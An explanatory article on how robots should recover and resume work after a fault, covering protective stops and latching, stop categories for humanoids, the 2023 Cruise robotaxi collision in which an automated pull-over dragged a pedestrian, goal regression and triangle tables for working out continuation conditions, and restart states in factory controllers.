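# Resuming robot operation after a fault: what must be restored and who may authorise it

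## From fault to normal work: the steps and the terms

Robots can stop mid-task because a sensor fails, a person steps in the way, or a gripper closes on nothing. Most have to resume work afterwards, but two questions must be answered first: whether the conditions that the rest of the job depends on hold again, and who may authorise the robot to continue. These questions apply to factory arms, humanoids, robots controlled by learned models, and driverless cars.

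A mobile robot with one arm is carrying a tray of 12 refrigerated vials from a cold store to a hospital ward when it hits a trolley in a corridor and stops. Before it moves again, someone or something must establish whether anyone is hurt or standing where the robot would go next, whether the gripper still holds the tray with all 12 vials intact, and how long the vials have been out of the cold. The collision may have shifted a camera, which would make the robot's estimate of its own position wrong. The ward may also have got its vials from somewhere else in the meantime. Even if these checks show that the robot can continue, someone must still authorise it to do so.

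### The terms

A *fault* is any failure or violated assumption, in the robot or its surroundings, that ends normal execution of the task. A fault can occur even when nothing in the robot is broken, as when the trolley stood on a planned route that was assumed to be clear. Normal execution, or *nominal execution*, means the robot is carrying out its task as planned, with its usual permissions and limits.

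The halt in the corridor is a *protective stop*. A safeguard or monitor triggers it to prevent harm, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine data standards, takes its definition from the robot safety standard ISO 10218: motion ceases for safeguarding purposes, and the controller keeps the program logic to make a restart easier. The OPC Foundation reports that the 2011 edition of the standard required at least one protective stop function to which external protective devices, such as a floor scanner, can connect. The trigger can also be inside the robot. Universal Robots' *Glossary* gives two causes for a protective stop that cuts the power at once: an exceeded safety limit and a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system. The current edition of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) covers emergency, protective and normal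 stops in separate clauses.

Keeping the program logic is convenient, but it preserves only the point the program had reached, not the physical state of the tray and vials. If the tray is no longer level or the vials are broken, the controller will resume the program at a step that no longer makes sense.

A protective stop is meant to leave the robot in a *safe state*. The OPC Foundation defines this as a state free of hazards, which suits an arm that stands still behind a fence. For a robot that balances or holds up a load, acceptable risk is a more workable standard. Reaching it may take power and active control, since an arm that goes limp drops the vials it is holding.

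*Recovery* means the actions that allow a task to continue after a fault. It has to restore both task preconditions and system preconditions. A *task precondition* is a fact about the world that a remaining step needs, such as the tray being in the gripper or the vials being upright and cold. A *system precondition* is a fact about the robot and its operation, such as valid calibration, working sensors or a current permission. The distinction is sometimes a matter of convention, since a tray in the gripper is also a fact about the gripper.

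One fault can disturb both the objects and the robot. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how robot manipulation models recover from failures, describes cases where objects had shifted or turned, so the robot could not directly reuse its earlier way of handling them, although the instruction and the target had not changed. In other cases, the main change was that the robot's end effector (the gripper or tool at the tip of the arm) had ended up in an awkward pose or near the edge of its workspace. The people who steered the robot out of these failures by remote control sometimes moved the arm back to a more controllable position before handling the object. They did this in only a small number of cases, and the examples are selected, but they make it plausible that grabbing the tray is not always the right first move.

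Reset and resumption are separate steps that are easily confused. *Reset* means clearing the stop so that the machine can accept a start command, and it must not cause motion. *Resumption* is the return to normal execution, after recovery and after permission. A passer-by could reset the robot in the corridor while the vials lie on the floor, but this would not fix the delivery. *Permission to resume* is a decision by an authorised party that a particular robot may continue a particular task under stated conditions.

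### Safe, possible, under way

In *Physical AI*, an October survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes that are often all called "recovery". Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazards. Task recovery restores the conditions for achieving the goal, which is recovery in the plain sense given above. Task resumption continues the execution. They warn that "achieving one does not guarantee the next", as the tray example shows.

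Suppose the robot backs away from the trolley, lowers the tray onto a bench and stands still. Nobody is in danger now, but two vials cracked in the collision, so the robot cannot deliver 12 intact vials to the ward. Even without the breakage, the job would be harder because the next step of the program requires the tray to be in the gripper. The safe response has undone a precondition of the task. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that when an arm stops while holding a cup, the stop changes the physical state and may invalidate what later actions assume. In their illustration, a robot carrying a mug may set it down as a fallback if there is a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it. Before the system proposes another action, something has to check that the area is clear and the load is stable, and establish what remains of the goal.

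Suppose a technician replaces the two vials and puts the tray back in the gripper while the rest are still cold enough. The task is possible again, but resumption can still fail if nobody has reset the controller, if the person responsible withholds permission, or if the robot restarts and does the wrong thing. *RESETTLE* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting failures in learned robot policies, reports a run in which a robot with a changed arm pose approached a wine bottle instead of opening a drawer as instructed, and recovery did not return it to the instructed task. In another run, a bowl struck the drawer and fell. Recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the loss was still unresolved when the run ended. These cases illustrate ways of failing but do not show how often each occurs.

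Resuming a task is a separate step from completing it. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a control system for a robot assistant that checks each separately. When the robot loses hold of an object, a recovery skill suspends the vision-language-action model (a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements), locates the object and grasps it again. The skill then lifts the object and measures the gripper's width to confirm the hold before transport continues. A separate component keeps assessing whether the task is complete, because a successful recovery "only enables the task to continue".

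In practice, systems do not always follow the order of the three outcomes. In *CarryOn*, the task can resume even if recovery fails. The arm tries to return to an earlier pose and opens its gripper, and the software then requests that the learned model resume with the original instruction and whatever remains of the budget for the attempt. That may be a sensible risk in an experiment, where another try has little downside, but it would be hard to defend with a tray of medicines. In *Recova* (2026), a recovery may restore a workable scene, from which the ordinary task policy continues, or it may finish the remaining work through a corrective action, which leaves nothing to resume.

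Gao and colleagues list joining these stages as an open problem in the field, because each stage has its own condition for success. They propose that researchers start competing methods from identical failed states and follow them through to resumption, assistance or justified termination without resetting the scene. They also distinguish restarting software from recovering a physical state. Saved models and task estimates help with a restart, but only new observations can confirm that the old plan still fits the robot and its surroundings.

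None of the three outcomes gives the robot permission to resume. Gao and colleagues do define *intervention authority*, which determines who or what can modify, reject or replace an action, and they want an independent mechanism to authorise execution only while the state estimates are fresh and the proposed action is admissible. Such a mechanism can keep the robot from driving into the trolley a second time, but it doesn't check whether the ward still wants the vials or whether a pharmacist would accept them after a collision.

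### Four layers and two claims

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from July, is the natural starting point for establishing who may authorise a robot to resume work. It covers what is needed to trust an artificial system that acts through a body. Its standard is "sustained safe success", which means that the system reliably completes its intended tasks while the risks stay within acceptable bounds. The survey divides the work of meeting this standard among four layers.

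The *model layer* proposes actions and indicates how uncertain the proposals are. In the corridor it might propose to carry on to the ward. The *system layer* turns authorised proposals into motion through sensors, computation, control and hardware, and limits the damage when something fails. It brakes at the trolley and holds the tray level. The *evidence layer* establishes which claims about the robot are justified, for instance that tests support its carrying trays of this weight where people walk. The *deployment layer* keeps such a claim valid while the robot is in use, through monitoring, management of authority, intervention, incident response and change control. Yang and colleagues describe the layers as "functional responsibilities rather than software modules", so a layer is identified by whoever or whatever does its job, not by a component with that label.

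The most important boundary for resumption is between the system layer and the deployment layer. Yang and colleagues separate the two by urgency. Physical protection must act before a hazard causes harm, and a human response would come too late for many contacts and falls, so protection stays automatic and local. Governing what the robot may do is less urgent, because a robot that is already standing safely in a corridor can usually wait for an answer.

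Recovery "must restore valid task preconditions before nominal execution resumes", and "authorization to resume belongs to the deployment layer". Both claims come from the sentence that ends a passage on fallback. A later passage adds system preconditions and lists some ways to restore both kinds, including looking again, replanning, regrasping, recalibrating, replacing a component and human inspection. It also allows resumption only after the condition is resolved and "authority is renewed". The word "renewed" implies that the permission under which the robot started is no longer valid after the fault.

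The claim about preconditions is hard to dispute, since a step that needs the tray in the gripper will fail without it. The difficulty is finding out which preconditions the remaining steps have and whether they hold. A reasonable engineer could, however, reject the claim about authority, which gives one party a power that it denies to another.

The survey is weak evidence on this point. Yang and colleagues, whose project leaders work at the company Xspark AI and at universities, describe their review as a structured synthesis of the literature and project materials they started from, not a complete systematic review. They cite no study for the sentence containing the two claims, and they run no experiment on either. They call their six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, non-normative, meaning not binding, and add that the scheme certifies nothing. They don't use that word for the four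 layers, but the layers also sort responsibilities without imposing any duty on a manufacturer or a hospital. The authority claim is therefore a proposal that needs support from arguments and practice elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also do not require a human to approve every restart, although the term "deployment layer" could suggest that they do. In their scheme, the check before a robot uses a capability can allow, restrict, deny or escalate the request. They ask for a record of "who or what controlled execution", so the controller could be a machine. At their level T4, a robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without depending on an immediate human response.

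In the corridor, the deployment layer might be the technician with the spare vials, the hospital pharmacy acting through a written rule on trays that have been in a collision, or a server that manages the whole fleet. It might even be a small program on the robot itself that applies a *standing permission*, which someone gave in advance for a defined class of faults. The claim rules out only letting the model that proposes to carry on approve its own proposal.

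In a draft vocabulary for robotics, ISO (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The definition does not specify who grants permission to use that ability, so a robot that resumes under a standing permission is still autonomous in this sense. The same draft defines the operator as a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, among other duties. An operator is therefore an obvious holder of the permission to resume, though not the only possible one.

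### The order of the steps

Any step can send the job back to an earlier one, or end it. Where safe completion is no longer possible, Yang and colleagues prefer a controlled failure to an unsafe outcome, and for the vials that may simply mean throwing them away and fetching 12 more. If the job does go on, the steps come in roughly this order:

1. Hold the stop, keep the robot and its load in a safe state, and find out what state things are in.
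2. Work out which task and system preconditions the rest of the job needs.
3. Carry out the recovery, and check that those preconditions hold.
4. Reset the machine, without causing motion.
5. Obtain permission to resume from the deployment layer.
6. Start the robot again, and keep checking that it is doing the task.

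## Holding the stop and finding out what state things are in

Suppose the trolley in the hospital corridor rolls away two seconds after the collision, and the robot's floor scanner detects a clear path. If the protective stop lasted only as long as its trigger, the robot would start moving at once, with the tray crooked and perhaps with someone's foot in front of a wheel.

### Keeping the stop in place

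Engineers prevent this by *latching* the stop, which means that the controller stores the stop and keeps it after the trigger has gone. The logic fits on one line, which the controller works through many times a second:

*stop now = trigger present, OR (stop a moment ago AND no reset)*

A trigger sets the stop, which stays in place after the trigger disappears until someone resets it. Pressing reset while the trigger is still present does nothing, because the trigger sets the stop again.

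Latching matters most with sensors that detect a person entering an area but can't detect that the person is still there. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, trips when someone walks through it. Once the person has passed through, the beams are unbroken again, even though the person is now inside with the robot.

A latch only blocks motion commands. It can't hold up an arm or brake a wheel, so what the machine does next depends on its brakes and on whether it still has power. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories by what happens to that power. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for governing robots once they are in use, summarise them along these lines:

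| Stop category | Motion | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: the machine coasts or brakes to a halt | Off immediately |
| 1 | Controlled deceleration | Off after the deceleration |
| 2 | Controlled deceleration | Stays on |

The category numbers do not rank the stops by safety. Category 0 relies on the least equipment, since no software error can drive a motor that has no power, and few options are better for a fenced-off arm with good brakes. On the tray robot, however, a sudden halt may throw the vials off the tray. Category 2 keeps the tray level but relies on the controller, which may be the part that failed. Eide and Holt therefore base the choice on a risk assessment rather than a default. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues more broadly that no single response is safe everywhere, since even an immediate stop can be hazardous, for instance while the robot is in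 contact with something.

### A humanoid that falls when the power goes

This problem is most severe for two-legged robots. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a work cell they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot picks up and puts down a one-inch cube at two stations along a conveyor. The cell measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of its edge, and a light curtain guards the side open to people.

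The safety chain covers detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain and an emergency stop button feed a fail-safe input module. A safety-rated programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, evaluates their signals and determines whether a stop is needed. If so, it sends a stop demand by radio to a software controller on the robot, which commands the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The radio link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers its messages and requires them to arrive within a time limit, so the robot also comes to a standstill if the connection is lost.

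After any stop, the safety logic latches and blocks motion until an operator clears the intrusion or releases the button, and then acknowledges the stop on a control panel. Ding and colleagues adopt this rule to comply with the machinery standards, which ban automatic restart.

In an ordinary machine, the reaction part consists of contactors, which are heavy switches that cut the power. Ding and colleagues compare their cell with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which two monitored contactors have a calculated probability of dangerous failure of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers can calculate this figure because contactors wear out in well-documented ways. The humanoid has no equivalent. It stays upright only while its motors push and its balance software keeps correcting, so cutting the power during a step makes it fall, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect.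 The standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which is false for a walking biped. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*.

Stopping harder doesn't close the gap, because a halt that is too abrupt can disturb the robot more than the balance software can absorb. If the stop demand arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The mechanical stop alone takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the standard for placing safeguards, covers about 1.8 metres, which is more than the short side of the cell. The true bound may be longer, because the 1.1 seconds seems to include the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds rather than the 192 milliseconds allowed before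 the link counts as lost. With the larger figure, the total is almost 1.3 seconds, or about 2 metres of walking.

Ding and colleagues tested the loss of communication by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting a cable and stopping the PLC, with three trials of each. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not topple. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one such stop in five ended in a fall, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no falls in twelve trials. They leave trials of repeated resets, false alarms and stopping distance at different speeds to a later study, so although the manual reset rule is a sensible design, they report no results on its reliability.

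Ding and colleagues argue that engineers can assess the sensors and the PLC by established methods, up to the top performance level for machine safety functions. They don't claim this for the complete humanoid. The robot's onboard computer is ordinary hardware, and nobody has established a failure probability for the software that receives the stop message or for the balancing itself. They tentatively liken the halt to stop category 1, although a robot that must stay powered to stand looks closer to category 2 in the table above. To settle the category, they would have to verify whether and when the power finally goes off.

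The tray robot can usually stand in its corridor until somebody answers, because it needs no power or computation to stay safe. But a humanoid has to keep balancing for as long as the diagnosis takes, and a failure of its balance software during that time creates a new hazard. Somebody may have to support the robot or lower it to a stable posture before anyone investigates why it stopped.

### Taking away permission without stopping

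A robot can also lose its permission to work at a moment when it should keep moving. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that is halfway through lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Its behaviour has drifted outside its approved limits, so whoever governs it has good reason to withdraw its authority, but freezing the arms would leave the patient hanging. They conclude that withdrawing authority and physically stopping are separate acts, and that the risks of stopping need to be weighed separately.

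Under the proposed graduated sequence, the robot loses its full authorisation and falls back to a restricted mode. It slows down and continues the current action to a safe intermediate point, such as returning the patient to a supported position, then asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop of category 1 or 2. An immediate category 0 stop remains available for collisions, breaches of a force limit and sudden exits from the approved area.

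That last provision fits badly with the rest. Eide and Holt allow a category 0 stop "regardless of task state", but removing power would do the most harm when a humanoid is holding a patient. The sequence is also only a proposal. Eide and Holt have run no experiments or simulations, give no time limits for the steps, and leave open whether withdrawing authority is itself a safety function that needs a reliability rating. Their distinction doesn't depend on any of this, since the patient example is enough to support it.

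A stationary robot can move at any moment if its planning software is still permitted to start the next step. A latched stop prevents that movement whatever commands the software sends, which is the main practical reason to latch the stop before anyone starts diagnosing the fault.

### Sorting what the robot has recorded

The log of a stop usually identifies the trigger reliably but is poor evidence of the cause. In the Siemens cell, either a person or the robot can break the light curtain, and the PLC records the same trip in both cases. An operator who finds the robot's arm in the beams may reasonably conclude that the arm tripped the curtain, but the arm's position does not rule out that someone walked in behind it.

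The commands sent to the robot are also an unreliable guide to its current state. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption during handling may leave the state of the workpiece unknown, so the cube could be in the fingers, on the conveyor or on the floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a general gap between actions and consequences, in which the same command has different physical results depending on the starting state. Lifting the arm is harmless if the hand is empty, but may not be if a sleeve is caught in it. The diagnosis therefore has to start from what the sensors measured and when they measured it.

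The faster a quantity changes, the sooner a reading of it goes out of date. For the tray robot, a temperature reading from half a minute ago is probably still good enough to judge the vials. A position estimate from half a second ago may be useless, because the collision could have pushed the robot sideways without turning its wheels. The survey lists stale estimates, drifting sensors and communication delays among the faults that can invalidate the assumptions behind an action that was reasonable when the model proposed it.

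A recent estimate can also be wrong because it comes from the damaged part. If the trolley knocked the camera out of line, a new picture of a level tray proves little, since a tilted camera can make a tilted tray look level. More pictures from that camera would have the same problem, so the diagnosis needs a check that would not fail for the same reason. A second camera may not qualify because, according to the survey, redundant components can share software, communication, calibration or power. A force sensor in the wrist could confirm the tray's weight, but not that it is level. A nurse can walk over and check both the tray and the floor around the robot.

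Data about where people are deserves the most suspicion. A sensor that detects nobody shows only that nobody is in the area it covers. The robot's own body often blocks its view of the space right beside and beneath it, where a person is likely to be after a collision. If someone was close to the robot just before impact and has since disappeared from its data, the safe assumption is that the person is still there.

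### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A driverless car in San Francisco moved without making that assumption. It belonged to Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The most detailed technical account is a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy with a Californian regulator, together with a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

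The car began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before it hit the woman at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h). To choose a response, its collision software had to determine which side of the car the impact was on, using the object tracks from the last moments before contact. By then most of her was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the published reports, attributes this to the car's own body blocking the view. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, although she had been in front of the car and its left front wheel had run over her.

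Because the software had classified the collision as a side impact, it ordered an "outermost lane stop", a pull-over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal collision. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after impact and began to move again at 1.83 seconds. A second error contributed to the restart. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for this kind of stop, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software did not accept its position.

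The car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, and it never established that a person was under the car. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the other wheels, which put it into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact. It came to its final rest at 8.8 seconds. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet while the software looked for a place to pull over.

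The second movement was an automatic pull-over, not a resumed trip. The car had no passengers, and its software was still responding to the collision by trying to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The case therefore does not show what happens when somebody wrongly permits a robot to resume, but it does show that a movement meant to reduce risk can injure someone if it starts from a wrong estimate of where people are. Resuming a task carries the same danger, as does any recovery action that moves the robot.

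Official records agree on the sequence. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the car came to a complete stop and then attempted to pull over with the pedestrian beneath it. The DMV concluded that this maneuver, which dragged the pedestrian, increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. Cruise conceded the central error in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 of its driving systems, and stated that the car would have remained stationary with the corrected software. These accounts all depend heavily on the car's own recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, although Cruise had no motive to invent this failure.

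Exponent found that the car's response changed because the software lost track of the pedestrian's position, not because it stopped classifying her as a pedestrian. The collision software treats everything that is not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so losing that label made no difference. Better recognition of people would not by itself have kept the car still if the software had continued to place her at the side.

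The car already had some of the information that might have corrected the mistake. It had tracked a pedestrian in the next lane, lost her around the moment of the first collision, and then hit something. Koopman argues that this history should have been enough to suspect that someone was nearby and hurt. The lidar's view was blocked, but the camera images and wheel speeds came from other sensors. They weren't used early enough to affect the choice between staying and moving. The car did stop because of the wheel speeds, without identifying what was wrong, which illustrates that a robot needs a full diagnosis to leave but not to stay where it is.

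Cruise designed the pull-over to reduce the danger and disruption that a stationary car causes in a traffic lane at night. On this occasion there was almost nothing to gain from it, because the car was already in the outermost lane, and a person could die if the estimate was wrong. Cruise calculated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once in every 10 to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is hard to find by testing, which is another reason to make the car wait by default when it has just hit something it cannot locate.

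Koopman would have required at least an override from Cruise's remote assistance centre before the car moved again. The staff had no chance to intervene, because although they connected to the car within about five seconds, it was already pulling over. It is less clear whether they would have kept it still. In notes of interviews that a Cruise employee held the following week, one operator recalled seeing "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, which is hard to reconcile with a side impact. But according to notes from a company meeting the morning after the collision, Remote Assistance thought it was a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the designed response. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the two operators quoted in the interview notes, because one declined and the other did not reply.

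How well a human checked the scene would have mattered as much as whether one checked at all. The first clip the car sent to the centre lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. An operator relying on that clip alone could have seen that the car had hit a person, but not where she was afterwards. The left-side camera showed her position, and somebody would have had to check it before letting the car move.

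## Working out what must be true before the task can continue

Diagnosis usually reveals far more facts than the rest of the job depends on. In the hospital corridor, the robot is 40 centimetres to the left of its planned path, the trolley has a dent, the cold store has locked itself, and one of the 12 vials is on the floor. The vial probably matters and the dent doesn't, but a robot or a hurried technician needs a more reliable way than a hunch to decide which facts matter.

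The usual method works backwards from the goal through the remaining steps. The result is the *continuation condition*, which is everything that must be true now for the rest of the plan to run and reach its goal.

### Goal regression

Planning researchers call this method *goal regression*. It requires three lists for every step: the facts the step needs before it can start, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, use it to learn reusable plans. They write one backward step as

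*regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)*

Here *g* is the set of facts wanted after step *a*, *add(a)* is the set of facts the step makes true, and *pre(a)* is the set of facts it needs beforehand. The formula removes from *g* the facts the step will supply, then adds the facts it needs. It applies only if the step makes none of the wanted facts false, because otherwise the step cannot end in *g* from any starting situation. Chen and colleagues also require the step to supply at least one wanted fact, which keeps useless steps out of the plan.

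For a plan of *n* steps, the same operation runs from the end to the beginning:

*Cₙ = goal, and Cᵢ₋₁ = regr(Cᵢ, aᵢ) for i = n, n − 1, …, 1*

*C₀* is the condition for running the whole plan, and *Cₖ* is the condition for carrying on once *k* steps are done.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to bring in a cake from the backyard. To put the cake down in the kitchen, which is the last step, the robot must already be there holding it. One step earlier, it must be in the backyard holding the cake. These conditions don't include the dog because no step depends on it, so nobody has to check where the dog is before the robot continues.

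### The tray, worked backwards

Four steps remain for the tray robot: finish the carry, open the refrigerated cabinet on the ward, place the tray inside, and close the cabinet. The vials may be out of the cold for 15 minutes in total. Six minutes have passed, and the remaining steps take four minutes: two and a half for the carry and half a minute for each of the others.

The example needs two adjustments before the formula fits. Regression works between steps, but the collision happened during the carry, so the rest of the carry has to count as a separate step that starts wherever the robot now stands. The cabinet also needs a motorised door that opens on command, because the robot's only arm is holding the tray. With an ordinary handle, the robot would need an empty gripper to open the door and a full one to place the tray. Regression would then produce a condition in which the gripper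 is both empty and full, which would show that the plan could never have worked.

The goal is that the tray is in the cabinet with 12 intact vials on it, the door is shut, and the vials have been out of the cold for at most 15 minutes. The table works backwards from this goal, so its last row is the continuation condition.

| Step, last first | Needs | Makes true | What must hold before the step | Longest time already out of the cold |
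|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the cabinet | door working, door open | door shut | tray in cabinet, 12 intact vials, door working, door open | 14½ min |
| Place the tray | robot at cabinet, tray in gripper, door open, shelf free | tray in cabinet | 12 intact vials, door working, door open, robot at cabinet, tray in gripper, shelf free | 14 min |
| Open the cabinet | robot at cabinet, door working | door open | 12 intact vials, door working, robot at cabinet, tray in gripper, shelf free | 13½ min |
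| Finish the carry | tray in gripper, route clear | robot at cabinet | 12 intact vials, door working, tray in gripper, shelf free, route clear | 11 min |

Placing the tray empties the gripper and fills the shelf, but no later step needs a full gripper or a free shelf, so the formula applies throughout. Because the time limit doesn't fit into lists of facts, it is calculated separately, by working backwards through the steps and subtracting each one's duration from the limit.

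The carry has to restart by minute 11, and it is now minute 6, so recovery and permission have to share five minutes. If the technician spends four of them picking things up, the person who gives permission has one minute to read and answer the request. The five minutes include no slack, so if a busy corridor makes the carry take three and a half minutes, only four remain. Setting the tray down on a bench as a precaution would also use some of this time, because picking it up again adds a step.

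Comparing the last row with the diagnosis shows which conditions hold, which must be restored and which are still unknown. The tray is still in the gripper, so that condition holds. The route is not clear, because the trolley is half across it and there may be broken glass in front of a wheel. Someone must clear it, which they can do with a broom. Nobody yet knows whether the shelf is free and the cabinet door works. The robot needs both at the end of the job, but regression identifies them now, so someone can check by phoning the ward. Otherwise the robot would spend two and a half of its remaining minutes driving there to find out.

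Much of the diagnosis no longer matters. The locked cold store was relevant when the robot collected the vials, but no remaining step goes back there. The robot also does not have to return to its planned path if it has a clear route to the cabinet from where it is. A program that simply tried to undo the effects of the collision might well waste time restoring both.

The condition of 12 intact vials is hard to meet. If the cold store is three minutes away on foot, a technician needs six minutes to fetch a replacement, one more than the time limit allows. Putting the fallen vial back on the tray is quicker and might satisfy the condition as written if the glass is whole, but a pharmacist would have to decide whether a vial that has been on the floor is fit for a patient. Nobody can restore the lost time, because putting the vials back in the cold does not cancel the minutes they have already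 spent out of it.

The original task is then impossible. Someone authorised to change the task could decide that the robot should deliver 11 vials now and that somebody will bring the twelfth later. The calculation stays the same except that "12 intact vials" becomes "11 intact vials", which is already true, so only the route still needs clearing. The robot could work out and propose this option but should not adopt it by itself, because a ward that needs 12 doses may prefer to wait for a complete new tray.

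Regression also takes the goal for granted, so somebody has to check that the ward still wants the vials before the calculation starts.

### Triangle tables

The idea of storing these conditions alongside the plan is more than 50 years old. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. The researchers stored each plan as a *triangle table* so that PLANEX could determine what each part of the plan was for.

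Every step has a row with the facts it needs, and a final row holds the goal. The columns show where those facts come from: the situation at the start, or one of the earlier steps. The original tables also list facts that nothing depends on and mark the ones that matter. With only the marked facts, the tray plan looks like this:

| Needed for | True at the start | From the carry | From opening | From placing | From closing |
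|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry | tray in gripper, route clear | | | | |
| 2. Open | door working | robot at cabinet | | | |
| 3. Place | tray in gripper, shelf free | robot at cabinet | door open | | |
| 4. Close | door working | | door open | | |
| 5. Goal | 12 intact vials | | | tray in cabinet | door shut |

Fikes and his co-workers call the condition for each remaining stretch of the plan a *kernel*. The kernel for step 3 consists of the entries in row 3 and below that lie to the left of the "From placing" column. These are the facts that step 3 or a later step needs and that the plan will not supply from step 3 onwards: tray in gripper, shelf free, robot at cabinet, door open, door working and 12 intact vials. Regression gave the same six facts for the moment before the tray is placed.

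Researchers disagree on who should be credited with regression. The earliest source Chen and colleagues cite is the 1972 paper, while *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* names Waldinger, whose paper came later, as probably the first to discuss it in AI.

PLANEX checks the kernels starting from the goal. If the goal kernel is true, it halts. Otherwise it tries the kernel for the last step, then the one before that, until it finds a true one. It carries out the step for that kernel and then searches again. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. This search skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that have failed, without a separate rule for either. If a nurse takes the tray out of the gripper, puts it in the cabinet and leaves the door open, PLANEX would go straight to closing the door.

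Fikes and colleagues say this strategy has "a rather optimistic bias". The bias can cause errors after a collision, because PLANEX tests its kernels against the robot's internal model of the world. If a knocked camera wrongly shows the tray in the cabinet, the robot will skip the delivery and shut an empty cabinet.

### When the condition fails

If the lists are right, regression gives the exact condition under which a fixed plan with simple steps will work. If the condition doesn't hold, that plan fails, but a different one may still succeed. For example, the robot might reach the ward by another corridor even if the trolley is stuck.

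The condition becomes less exact when some facts follow from others. "Route clear" might follow from either of two lifts running, under a rule that planners call an *axiom*. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) extend regression to plans with axioms but keep each condition as a plain list of values, because lists are quick to compute and compare. A plain list cannot express "lift A or lift B". Their most selective method keeps a set of facts that was enough to make the original plan work, so it would require lift A even when lift B is running. The resulting condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the tray robot fails such a check, the delivery may still be possible, so there is reason to look for another plan or ask somebody.

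Little and Muise tested how often such conditions let a disturbed plan continue. They simulated plans from eight families of planning problems, including lifts, block stacking and a maze that shifts, with 10,000 runs per problem and setting. In each run, they changed one randomly chosen variable at a random point and checked whether any stage of the plan still applied. In one family, the conditions could leave out 73% of the basic variables on average. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with very few basic variables, they could leave out none.

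They conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half of the time, but the recovery rates in their results table are lower. Averaged over the eight families, the rate was about 37% for the smallest problem in each and 19% for the largest. It fell only from 67% to 48% for the lift problems, but from 41% to 0.2% for the maze. A real collision may also do more damage than these tests simulated, since it can move the robot, tilt the tray and break a vial at once, whereas each simulated run changed a single variable.

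### Restart states: when controller and machine disagree

An engineer can use regression to work out what the rest of a plan needs, but someone must also know how much of the plan is done. A factory controller records this progress, but a fault can make the record wrong.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have worked on this problem since at least 2010. *Generation of restart states for manufacturing cell controllers* (Andersson, Lennartson and colleagues, 2011) describes how to generate the points to which a controller can return after a repair. *Calculating Restart States for Systems Modeled by Operations Using Supervisory Control Theory* (Bergagård and Fabian, 2013) is the fullest openly available account. In its model, the controller records each operation as not started, executing or completed. The machines and the product have separate physical states, such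 as a part sitting in a fixture or a robot standing idle. During normal production, the record and the physical states change together.

The controller's record and the machine's actual state can differ when a part slips out of its fixture while the controller still has the clamping operation as completed. The repair often increases the mismatch, because a technician may have to drive the robot to its home position to reach a broken gripper. Bergagård and Fabian therefore consider it reasonable to assume that controller and machine disagree after every repair. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata* (Alves and Pena, 2020) adds lost messages and deliberate attacks as causes, after which the machine has done something that the controller never registered.

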